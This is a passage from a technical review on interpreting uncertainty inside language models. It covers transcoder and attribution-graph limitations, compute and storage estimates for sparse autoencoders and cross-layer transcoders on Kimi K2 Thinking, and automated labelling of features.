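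The transcoder's small errors in each layer add up. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions, without correcting the errors, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives a figure of about 50%.

This is a harder test than the one in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. A small error can more easily change the top token when several tokens have similar probabilities. But uncertainty research is about these prompts, so the lower figure is more relevant.

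The error nodes hide this problem because they make the output match the original model's whether or not the transcoder has learned the right features. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. It was 0.61 in one graph from the 18-layer model, compared with 0.37 on the same prompt for a transcoder with separate features for each layer. In one of the worst cases, Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

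Ameisen and colleagues also changed activations in both the 18-layer model and its frozen copy and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reduced reconstruction error but made this mismatch slightly worse, which is a concern because the method would need many more features on a frontier-size model.

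*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also measures accuracy within a layer separately from accuracy of the whole model. It compares transcoders with simplified networks that keep only the most useful of the model's own neurons. The transcoders predicted MLP outputs about as well as some of the simplified networks, but matched the original model's next-token probabilities substantially worse than all of them. Training may explain part of this difference, because the simplified networks had corrections trained directly on those probabilities.

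### Missing attention circuits

A graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that step happens when the model chooses which tokens to attend to.

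Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as given, which is a serious gap for research on uncertainty because many experiments use multiple choice. A graph would also leave out the unknown-name feature's effect on attention in Gemma 2. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, it could show confidence information moving from the newline to the rating, but not why the final token attends to the newline.

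Neuronpedia now offers a version of circuit tracing from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention. Explaining attention requires pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so tracing attention may be much harder in a large model.

### Why suppression is hard to see

Attribution graphs show only active features, but the "can't answer" circuit works by making features inactive. In the earlier example, the refusal feature received 3 from the chat format. If a "known answer" feature contributes −5, the total is −2, below the threshold of 1. The refusal feature then has a strength of zero, so neither it nor the connection that suppressed it appears in the graph.

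For a confident false answer, the graph would therefore show the features that produced the answer but not the missing refusal, which a researcher most needs to explain. Lindsey and colleagues found it by comparing the Jordan prompt with the Batkin prompt, where the refusal features were active, and adding the inactive features to the Jordan graph.

That approach works when researchers can write a similar prompt on which the model declines. They may not be able to do this for a kind of uncertainty that nobody has described yet, which removes much of the method's advantage over a probe. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features and recording which inactive ones turn on. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so removing them one at a time would take about 4,700 runs for a 20-token prompt. That is feasible for a few prompts, but it would miss a refusal that either of two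 features can suppress alone.

### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

Suppose recognising a name activates a signal that the model can probably answer, and that signal suppresses the refusal. A CLT could learn features that link the name directly to the suppressed refusal. It would predict every layer's output correctly but describe the wrong circuit, because the middle step would be missing.

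The training penalty may encourage this. For feature i, it is

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\,a_i\big)$$

where λ and c are constants and ‖W‖ is the length of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined length is √9 = 3. Nine separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 9. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the single feature also costs at most λ, however strong it is. The penalty therefore favours one early feature that writes to many layers over a chain of features that each do one step.

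An experiment on a tiny hand-built network shows that this can happen. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d. It first checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then checks whether both are true. A CLT reproduced its output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer had learned a lookup table of input combinations. Training an ordinary transcoder for each layer preserved the two steps.

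Gemma 2 2B shows signs of the same problem. In graphs from a CLT, nearly all the influence on the top prediction came from features in the first two layers, while in graphs from per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. When the model completed a standard software licence, the CLT suggested pure memorisation, but the per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of verbs. These features were also active on unrelated lists, and suppressing them changed the verb's form, so the model probably uses them.

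However, nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the per-layer transcoders could be showing steps that Gemma doesn't perform, or the CLT could have missed some features for other reasons. The hand-built network has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impractical in a real model, which has many more. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters.

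But a replacement score doesn't show whether a transcoder has skipped steps, because one that skips steps can still account for most of the output. Ameisen and colleagues count shorter paths as an advantage of CLTs. In one pair of their graphs, the average path had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Skipping steps would also shorten the paths, and they acknowledge this risk. In one example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers, but the CLT graph doesn't show this interaction.

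Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a CLT with an already known circuit. Given a prompt about a war that began in 1711, GPT-2 Small predicts an end year whose last two digits are greater than 11. Earlier work found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones across a wide range of start years. The CLT also found useful features, but some promoted large numbers whatever the start year, and one responded only to start years from 06 to 14. Narrow features like that one resemble feature splitting in SAEs. Goodfire considers the replication successful and sees hints that CLTs represent the computation differently.

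This criticism applies only partly to Haiku's "can't answer" circuit. Its graph includes intermediate "known answer" features, and changing them altered what the original model wrote. These interventions are good evidence that the features affect refusal, but much weaker evidence that the model uses exactly the steps in the graph, in that order. To test the steps, researchers could block what one layer passes to the next and check whether recognition still suppresses refusal.

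### The largest model with a circuit for uncertainty

The largest model with a published circuit for uncertainty is probably Claude 3.5 Haiku, although its unpublished size makes this impossible to confirm. No study from 2026 seems to have traced such a circuit through individual features in a larger model. Among models of known size, the answer depends on how much detail counts as a circuit:

| What the researchers traced | Largest model | Behaviour |
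|---|---|---|
| Individual features | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | Declining to answer |
| Whole MLP layers and attention heads | Qwen2.5 7B | Overconfident ratings |
| Routes between token positions | Gemma 3 27B | Verbal confidence |

The second row comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that nine of the ten most important components in Qwen2.5 7B were the same on two sets of questions. But an MLP layer does many unrelated jobs, so knowing which layers matter doesn't reveal what they represent. Kumaran and colleagues showed where confidence information travels in Gemma 3 27B, but not which features carry it.

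The open tools for tracing features began with much smaller models. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) lists public CLTs for only Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the mechanisms in such small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku. Transcoders now exist for larger open models, including a Qwen 3.5 mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*), but they haven't yet led to a published circuit for uncertainty.

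*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" after proposing the answer 70, a behaviour that might involve uncertainty. The main causes were features that simply promote words for backtracking. The graph contained no features for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty, and the proposed answer had no meaningful influence on the "Wait".

That is some evidence that "Wait" can be a stylistic habit rather than a sign of doubt. But the study traces only one response, and its transcoders capture only what reasoning training added to the base model, so an uncertainty signal that the base model already had would not appear as a feature in the graph.

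## Compute and storage for a trillion-parameter model

No published circuit for uncertainty comes from a model known to be very large, and the compute required is one likely reason. On Kimi K2 Thinking, a correctness probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with two million features would take at most a few hundred GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take hundreds of thousands.

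The estimates in this section use the sizes in the public model card *Kimi K2 Thinking*, which lists 61 layers, a residual stream vector of 7,168 numbers, and 32 billion parameters active on each token. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Processing one token takes about two FLOPs per active parameter, or about 64 billion FLOPs in total.

### Goodfire's harvest

The reported figures for Kimi K2 Thinking come from Goodfire's own account. The company saved activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. Each node, a server with eight GPUs, processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes needed

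$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{10 \times 14{,}000} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds} \approx 6 \text{ hours}$$

or about 480 GPU-hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, which is 11,000 bytes per token. At two bytes per number they would have taken 43 TB, so compression saved less than a quarter.

These figures are plausible. Processing 3 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which implies running an H100, a common data-centre GPU, at roughly 11% of its peak speed. Goodfire doesn't say how large its SAE was or how much compute it took to train, so those requirements have to be calculated.

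### Why inference servers make saving activations hard

On a small model, a researcher can add a few lines of code that save the activations at a chosen layer. That approach is far too slow for a trillion-parameter model. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's harvest of activations would have taken about a year. Goodfire instead modified SGLang, an inference server that companies use to run large models quickly for many users. The methods that make such servers fast also make it hard to tell which activation belongs to which text.

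Suppose three documents arrive with 500, 2,000 and 9,000 tokens. To keep the GPUs busy, the server may join the first two to the first 1,500 tokens of the third and process them as one block of 4,000 tokens. The rest of the third document follows in later blocks. The code that saves the activations has to record where each document starts and which part of it each block contains. A mistake could attach the label for one question to the activations for another, ruining a probe's training data without any visible error.

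Kimi K2 Thinking is also too big for one GPU. Goodfire split every layer across eight GPUs, each of which computed part of the result. Goodfire saved the residual stream just after the server had combined these partial results, so it didn't have to assemble them separately.

Inference servers also prerecord sequences of GPU operations, called CUDA graphs, which make it difficult to add a step that saves activations only sometimes. Goodfire did not use these graphs because they mainly help during text generation. Training an SAE only requires the model to process existing text, which it can do many tokens at a time.

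Even at one layer, each node produces about 200 MB of activations per second before compression. Waiting for every vector to reach the disk would leave the GPUs idle, so Goodfire's code copies the vectors to a spare area of GPU memory and lets the model continue. Meanwhile, other threads move the vectors to ordinary memory, sort them by document, compress them and write them to disk.

The activations then have to be shuffled, because an SAE can otherwise learn patterns that come only from the order of the text. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how shuffling became a problem with 100 TB of data from a one-layer model. Every shuffling job had to read the whole dataset, which eventually took days. Anthropic switched to shuffling in several passes, each splitting the data into pieces a hundred times smaller. By its figures, two passes can handle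 10 TB and three 1,000 TB, so Goodfire's 33 TB would need three.

Other researchers no longer have to build all of this themselves. *vLLM-Lens*, a free tool in a UK government code repository, adds saving and steering to another inference server, vLLM. In a test on one GPU, it was about 20% slower than vLLM alone.

### How many activations an SAE needs

An SAE can train on the same stored activations several times. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) studied how many distinct activations an SAE needs before adding more stops helping. They trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the total amount of training fixed while varying how many times they used each activation, from once to 128 times.

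Quality rose quickly with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off. The table shows results for 1.28 billion total training examples, counting repeats. The last column gives the smallest number of distinct activations tested that brought explained variance within 0.005 of the best, followed by the next number tested.

| Features | Best explained variance | Distinct activations needed |
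|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 to 40 million |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 to 80 million |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 to 160 million |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 to 320 million |

For the smallest SAE, 20 million activations repeated 64 times worked almost as well as 1.28 billion distinct ones. This reduced storage from 9.5 TiB to 153 GiB. But the number of distinct activations needed grew in proportion to the dictionary size, at about 1,250 to 2,500 per feature.

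At that ratio, Goodfire's 3 billion activations would support an SAE with 1.2 to 2.4 million features. An SAE with 34 million features, the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would need 43 to 85 billion. Storing them at 11,000 bytes each, as for Kimi, would take 470 to 940 TB.

This extrapolates to a dictionary more than 250 times larger, and from an 8-billion-parameter model to one with a trillion parameters. Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting only once and always kept about 32 features active in these SAEs. They saw the same levelling off in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but tested only one dictionary size on those models. With 32,000 features, mathematical text needed 80 million distinct activations, compared with 40 million for Python code.

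The 16-million-feature SAE that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4 provides a rough check on the range. They used 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 per feature, and few features died. This matches the upper end, but fewer tokens might also have worked.

Results from Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that the ratio of training data to features falls as SAEs grow. Templeton and colleagues chose the training length for their largest SAE, which had 34 million features, to minimize loss for a given amount of compute. In their tests, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Because they used each activation only once, larger SAEs got less data per feature. A fixed ratio may therefore overstate how much data a large SAE needs, but most of the features in their largest SAE were dead, so it is a poor example of sufficient training.

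Repetition may also work less well in large dictionaries. In Koriagin and colleagues' fitted formula, each doubling of the dictionary multiplies the number of useful repeats by about 0.69. Going from 128,000 features to 2 million, which is four doublings, would leave about a quarter as many useful repeats, and going to 34 million would leave about a twentieth. Very large SAEs may therefore have to rely mostly on new activations.

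A further problem for uncertainty research is that explained variance is an average, and a rare feature hardly affects it. If a feature occurs on a share p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that U activations contain no example of it is

$$(1-p)^U$$

If a signal occurs once in 10 million tokens, 20 million activations would contain two examples on average, with about a 14% chance of containing none. An SAE could reach its highest explained variance on that data and still have no feature for the signal. Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would contain about 300 examples.

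### Why cross-layer transcoders cost so much more

The cost of a CLT grows quickly with a model's depth. In a model with L layers, features in the first layer write to all of them and need L sets of output weights, those in the second need L − 1, and so on. The total number of blocks of output weights is

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

An 80-layer model such as Llama 3.3 70B would need 3,240 blocks, compared with 80 if each layer had its own transcoder. Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, needs 351, so roughly tripling the depth multiplies the number of blocks by about nine.

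If N features are spread evenly over the layers and the residual stream vector has d entries, the number of parameters in the CLT is about

$$P = N d\left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

The 1 is for the input weights, and the fraction is the average number of output blocks per feature. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, 2 to compute the prediction and 4 to work out how to change the weights.

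Ameisen and colleagues give their own cost estimates for two open models, assuming that the GPUs run at 50% of peak speed:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | FLOPs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

The formula comes within 6% of both FLOP counts. The CLT for the larger model takes 18 times as many FLOPs to train, because it has 2.5 times as many features, trains on three times as many tokens and has 2.4 times as many parameters per feature.

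Haiku's largest CLT had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. A CLT of that size for Kimi K2 Thinking would have 6.9 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the model itself. Training it on the same number of tokens would take 6.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about 370,000 H100-hours at the same 50% efficiency. At 16 bytes per parameter, a typical amount during training, the CLT would fill the memory of about 1,400 H100s with 80 GB each.

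Storing and moving the data would also be difficult. The CLT needs the input and output of the MLP at all 61 layers, which is 122 vectors per token. At Kimi's compressed size, 16 billion tokens would take up about 21 PB. A node processing 14,000 tokens per second would produce about 24 GB of uncompressed data per second, so disks and network connections would probably slow the harvest well below Goodfire's rate.

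Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, involved storing more data than this, about 110 PB, and training over a trillion parameters. But the Gemma 3 models have at most 27 billion parameters, and a single CLT for Kimi would have far more trained parameters than the whole collection.

Transcoders with separate features for each layer would need much less compute and storage. With 30 million features, they would have 430 billion parameters and take about 23,000 H100-hours to train. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs do at least as well for the same training compute, because they need fewer features. However, a CLT feature has about five times as many parameters as a single-layer one in their 18-layer model, and would have 16 times as many in Kimi, so CLTs may lose this advantage in such a deep model.

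The code that Ameisen and colleagues used does the arithmetic even for the many features that are inactive on each token. They estimate that skipping this work could cut a CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about 30 for Kimi. A 30-fold cut would bring training down to roughly 12,000 H100-hours, although moving data between GPUs might then become the bottleneck.

They also suggest letting all features share transformations from one layer to the next, instead of giving every feature its own output weights for each layer. On Kimi, this would reduce the 6.9 trillion parameters to about 0.5 trillion. They haven't tried either change.

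### The three methods compared

The next table compares compute and storage requirements for Kimi K2 Thinking. R marks a figure that Goodfire reported or that follows directly from its report, and C marks a calculated figure. GPU-hours for training assume H100s at 50% of peak speed. The larger SAEs and the CLT train on each activation once, while the 16,000-feature SAE trains on 1.28 billion examples, including repeats, as in Koriagin and colleagues' experiment.

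| Tool and training data | GPU-hours to collect activations | GPU-hours to train | Total FLOPs | Stored data | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 120,000 answers | 19 to 380 (C) | under 1 (C) | 8 × 10¹⁸ (C) | 2 GB (C) | 7,169 (C) |
| SAE with 16,000 features, 20 to 40 million activations | 3 to 6 (C) | 1 (C) | 3 to 4 × 10¹⁸ (C) | 0.2 to 0.4 TB (C) | 230 million (C) |
| SAE with 2 million features, 3 billion activations | 480 (R) | 290 (C) | 7 × 10²⁰ (C) | 33 TB (R) | 29 billion (C) |
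| SAE with 34 million features, 43 to 85 billion activations | 6,800 to 13,600 (C) | 69,000 to 140,000 (C) | 1.3 to 2.5 × 10²³ (C) | 470 to 940 TB (C) | 490 billion (C) |
| CLT with 30 million features, 16 billion tokens | 2,600 (C) | 370,000 (C) | 6.6 × 10²³ (C) | 21 PB (C) | 6.9 trillion (C) |

The calculated training times are probably too low, since few teams would reach 50% efficiency on their first attempt. Making several passes over the data would also multiply the training times. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiment, the 128,000-feature SAE was still improving at 640 million examples, or 5,000 per feature. At 10,000 examples per feature, the 2-million-feature SAE would take about 1,900 GPU-hours to train instead of 290.

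Almost all of the probe's compute goes to running Kimi. The table uses the earlier estimate that finding enough wrong answers could take more than 120,000 graded answers, and assumes 1,000 tokens for each question and answer. The low figure of 19 GPU-hours is based on Goodfire's speed. The high figure is based on a test where *vLLM-Lens* evaluated three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model. It processed 371 samples in 4 minutes 26 seconds on 16 H100s, or about 1.2 GPU-hours. A run that small probably doesn't keep the GPUs busy, so the high figure likely overstates the GPU time per answer.

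But Goodfire's speed is for processing existing text, and a correctness probe needs answers generated by Kimi. Generation is slower because the model produces each answer one token at a time. If Kimi also generated 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the run would involve more than 600 million tokens and take at least 95 GPU-hours, even at Goodfire's speed. For a reasoning model, collecting data for a probe could therefore take as much GPU time as collecting it for a 2-million-feature SAE.

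Of the options in the table, the 16,000-feature SAE makes the best use of compute. If a very large model has one general uncertainty signal, this SAE could be enough to find it with about ten GPU-hours of compute. A larger model may need more features to reach the same quality, but even an SAE ten times as large would be practical. It would make sense to try this before training a dictionary with millions of features.

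The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the square of the number of features if the number of training activations grows in proportion to the number of features, because each extra feature then adds both parameters and training data. An SAE with 17 times as many features would then take about 290 times as much compute to train.

This helps explain why Templeton and colleagues think that finding all the features in every layer of a model would take much more compute than training the model did. Moonshot AI trained the Kimi K2 base model on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. By the same arithmetic, an SAE with a billion features would need at least 10²⁶ FLOPs for one layer, more than 30 times as much. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the field needs much more efficient algorithms.

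### Costs that recur with each new model

Templeton and colleagues say an SAE has to be trained only once, because it can then be used in many investigations. Looking for a new concept then takes only a few well-chosen prompts. Circuit tracing is similar, in that nearly all the compute goes into training the CLT. Computing one attribution graph takes roughly one backward pass through the model for each active feature. With 4,700 active features on a 20-token prompt, that is about 10¹⁶ FLOPs on Kimi, or less than a minute on one H100 at 50% efficiency.

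Researchers have to collect activations and train probes, SAEs and transcoders only once for a given model. A new model has different activations, so they have to repeat this work, grade the new model's answers and explain the new features. They can reuse the questions, the training text and much of the code.

*Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a model that already has a much larger successor. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 93 layers. At the same efficiency, Goodfire's harvest would take about 1,600 GPU-hours on K3 instead of 480, and a CLT would have 4,371 blocks of output weights, compared with 1,891 for K2.

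Researchers may also have to redo some of the engineering, because layers in K3 can attend to the residual streams of earlier layers. A later layer could therefore get an uncertainty signal directly from an earlier one. A search at a single layer might miss that signal, and an attribution graph would need extra paths.

### Who can pay

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, computing for the 2-million-feature SAE would cost about $2,300, well within a university group's budget. The 34-million-feature SAE would cost $230,000 to $460,000, and the CLT about $1.1 million. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, storing Goodfire's activations would cost about $660 a month, and storing the CLT's data about $430,000 a month. These estimates cover only successful runs, and a team would probably need several attempts to find good settings.

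For open models, the main barriers are money and engineering skill. *vLLM-Lens* needed 16 H100s to run Kimi K2.5, more than most academic groups own, but a group could rent them for a few hours. Neuronpedia has built an engine that can read and change activations at 34 points in DeepSeek V4 Flash while the model generates text at close to normal speed. Neuronpedia says the engine's speed lets it host larger models, so some researchers may not need their own GPUs.

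Only the developers can do this work on closed flagship models, however much an outside group can spend. They have the hardware, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have teams that have already trained large dictionaries.

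## Human and automated labelling of features and graphs

A trained SAE doesn't come with names for its features. Feature 24186 in Goodfire's SAE for DeepSeek R1, for example, has only an index, a direction and a strength on each token. Someone has to work out what it responds to before calling it a feature for backtracking, division or uncertainty. Language models can now write these labels for a fraction of a cent each. A team looking for one signal needs only a few dozen labels but has to check them carefully.

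### How a language model labels a feature

Automated interpretability means using a language model to describe the parts of another model. In the best-known early version, from 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a text. This method, called simulation, scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

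Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper pipeline for SAE features. It has three steps:

1. **Collect texts.** They ran the model and its SAEs on 10 million tokens of general text and recorded where each feature was active.
2. **Write a description.** Llama 3.1 70B read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and described the pattern.
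3. **Score the description.** A language model read the description and a new set of excerpts, and had to tell which ones activate the feature.

The third step has several versions. In detection, the scorer judges whole excerpts. In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Describing one feature as feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A vague description of another feature, as nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing.

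Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so fuzzing and detection match the human ratings about as well as simulation does, and they take less compute. Descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or by a person.

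A description can score highly and still be much too broad. Suppose the scorer flags 90 of 100 active excerpts and 10 of 100 inactive ones, for an accuracy of 90%. In ordinary text, a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of excerpts, so out of a million excerpts the same scorer would correctly flag at most 90 and wrongly flag about 100,000.

Harder tests reduce this problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write feature descriptions, and each tests the other's. The test uses random excerpts on which the feature is inactive, along with excerpts on which it is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. For a supposed uncertainty feature, the second kind might be texts about confusion or ignorance, which a loose description would probably also fit.

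### The cost of labelling every feature

The table applies Paulo and colleagues' costs to dictionaries of 1 million and 34 million features. Each score uses 100 excerpts per feature.

| Task | Per feature | 1 million features | 34 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02 cents | $200 | $6,800 |
| Detection score, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.6 cents | $5,900 | $200,000 |
| Fuzzing score, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.7 cents | $6,800 | $230,000 |
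| Detection and fuzzing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 cents | $117,000 | $4.0 million |
| Token-by-token simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2.19 | $2.2 million | $74 million |
| A person's reading | 1 minute (assumed) | 16,700 hours | 567,000 hours |

The $200 figure is probably too low. At the price per token that the scoring costs imply, the 40 excerpts alone would cost about $440 per million features. This hardly changes the total, because scoring costs much more than writing.

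At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would take about 8 years to label a million features and about 280 years to label 34 million. If 65% of the larger dictionary's features are dead, as in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, labelling the rest would take about 100 years.

Labelling an SAE's features can also cost more than training it. For an SAE with 2 million features, describing every feature and computing both Llama scores would cost about $26,000, or 11 times the estimated $2,300 for training compute. A team can avoid most of the labelling cost by describing every feature but scoring only a sample.

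Rare features also require more text to be processed, because the pipeline needs excerpts on which they are active. With 40 excerpts for the description and 100 for the score, a feature that is active once in 10 million tokens would need about 1.4 billion tokens. Running Kimi K2 Thinking on that much text would take roughly 220 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed, although a single run would provide excerpts for all the features.

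### Searching for one signal

A team that only wants an uncertainty signal can skip nearly all of this labelling. It can search for features that respond differently to questions on which the model's sampled answers agree and questions on which they differ, which requires labels for the questions but not for the features. People then read only the highest-ranked features, as Galichin and colleagues did with 200.

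Reading 50 features at 10 minutes each takes about 8 hours, whether the dictionary has 16,000 features or 34 million. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score 50 descriptions by both detection and fuzzing would cost about $6.

A larger dictionary produces more false positives. If 12 million live features had nothing to do with uncertainty, up to 600,000 could still pass a test at p < 0.05. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, correct for the number of tests and require a minimum difference between the groups. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2 to 4.0%. Testing the top 50 on new questions removes most of the remaining false positives, since only two or three of 50 irrelevant features would pass by chance.

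This search finds only signals for which someone can write contrasting prompts. To find an unexpected kind of uncertainty, researchers would have to browse the whole dictionary by its labels, which would require many more of the labels to be accurate.

### Two labels for feature 3904

In an SAE for GPT-2 Small listed on Neuronpedia, feature 3904 at layer 2 has two labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "confidence-related words or phrases", and GPT-4o mini as "terms related to confusion or uncertainty". Someone searching the labels for either confidence or uncertainty would find this feature.

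It probably represents neither, because it seems to respond to the word fragment "conf", which begins both "confidence" and "confusion". The tokens it promotes most include "lict", "irmation", "erences", "luence" and "idential", which become "conflict", "confirmation", "conferences", "confluence" and "confidential" when "conf" comes before them. The page lists no example texts, but the idea is easy to test, since the feature should be active on "conference" and inactive on "unsure".

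Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found a similar error in Gemma 2. A first description linked one feature to expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, which sounds relevant to how a model represents its own knowledge. After further tests, the leading descriptions all described the feature as responding to informal French.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Regexes* that descriptions of features in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent, and sometimes need manual relabelling. They propose a structured language instead, and descriptions written in it were as accurate as ordinary ones and more concise and consistent. This language may help distinguish a feature for a string of letters from one for an idea, but a structured description can still be wrong.

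### Text about doubt and the model's own doubt

A correct label can still mislead. For example, a feature labelled "expressions of uncertainty" may respond to any text in which a person is unsure, including text about facts the model can reliably recall. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about sentiment, where a feature may predict the sentiment of a text without contributing to the model's decision about it.

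The standard pipeline is badly suited to finding the model's own uncertainty, because the explainer receives the text and the feature's activation strengths but not the model's token probabilities. The excerpts for a real uncertainty feature might include an obscure surname, a date and a chemical formula, with no visible pattern. The explainer would write something like "names and numbers", which would get a low score. Short excerpts make this worse, since a question and its context often exceed 32 tokens.

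To separate the two kinds of feature, researchers can vary the wording and the model's knowledge independently. If the model behaves as expected on these prompts, the features should respond as follows:

| Prompt | Model's sampled answers | Feature for text about doubt | Feature for the model's own doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | Agree | Inactive | Inactive |
| "I'm not sure, but I think the capital of France is" | Agree | Active | Inactive |
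| "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" | Differ | Inactive | Active |
| "I'm not sure, but I think Michael Batkin plays the sport of" | Differ | Active | Active |

The second and third prompts are the important ones. Researchers would need to use many of each and measure agreement between answers, because a hedge in the prompt might itself make the model less sure.

Some features may do both jobs, as Ferrando and colleagues' feature for undisclosed facts seems to.

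Passing this test doesn't show that the model uses the feature, and even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the patched direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept but could not affect the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching changed the answer through a route the model hadn't been using.

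### Good scores from random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high automated interpretability scores show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then described and scored 100 features from each SAE.

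In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word "river", and the description "the word river" will predict the feature's activity well. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

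The features of trained models can still be meaningful despite this result. In the trained models' later layers, features responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. The random models' features did not show this change, and an average score does not capture the difference. An earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models did find that scores separated trained from random networks, and a study of chess models found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

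Heap and colleagues call the scores useful but insufficient. I think that is right, but model size matters. Random models scored relatively poorly at 70 million parameters, but the gap with trained models had narrowed by 6.9 billion. If that continues, average scores will be even less informative about an SAE for a frontier-size model.

A randomised copy of the model could also serve as a control in the search for uncertainty signals. If its activations separate low-uncertainty questions from high-uncertainty ones nearly as well as the real model's do, the signal probably comes from the wording of the questions.

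### Interpretability and steering

Features that are easy to describe aren't necessarily good for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They compared each SAE's average description score with its steering score. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

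The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so of two SAEs picked at random, the one with the better descriptions was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed how concentrated the next-token probabilities were, steering improved but the correlation disappeared.

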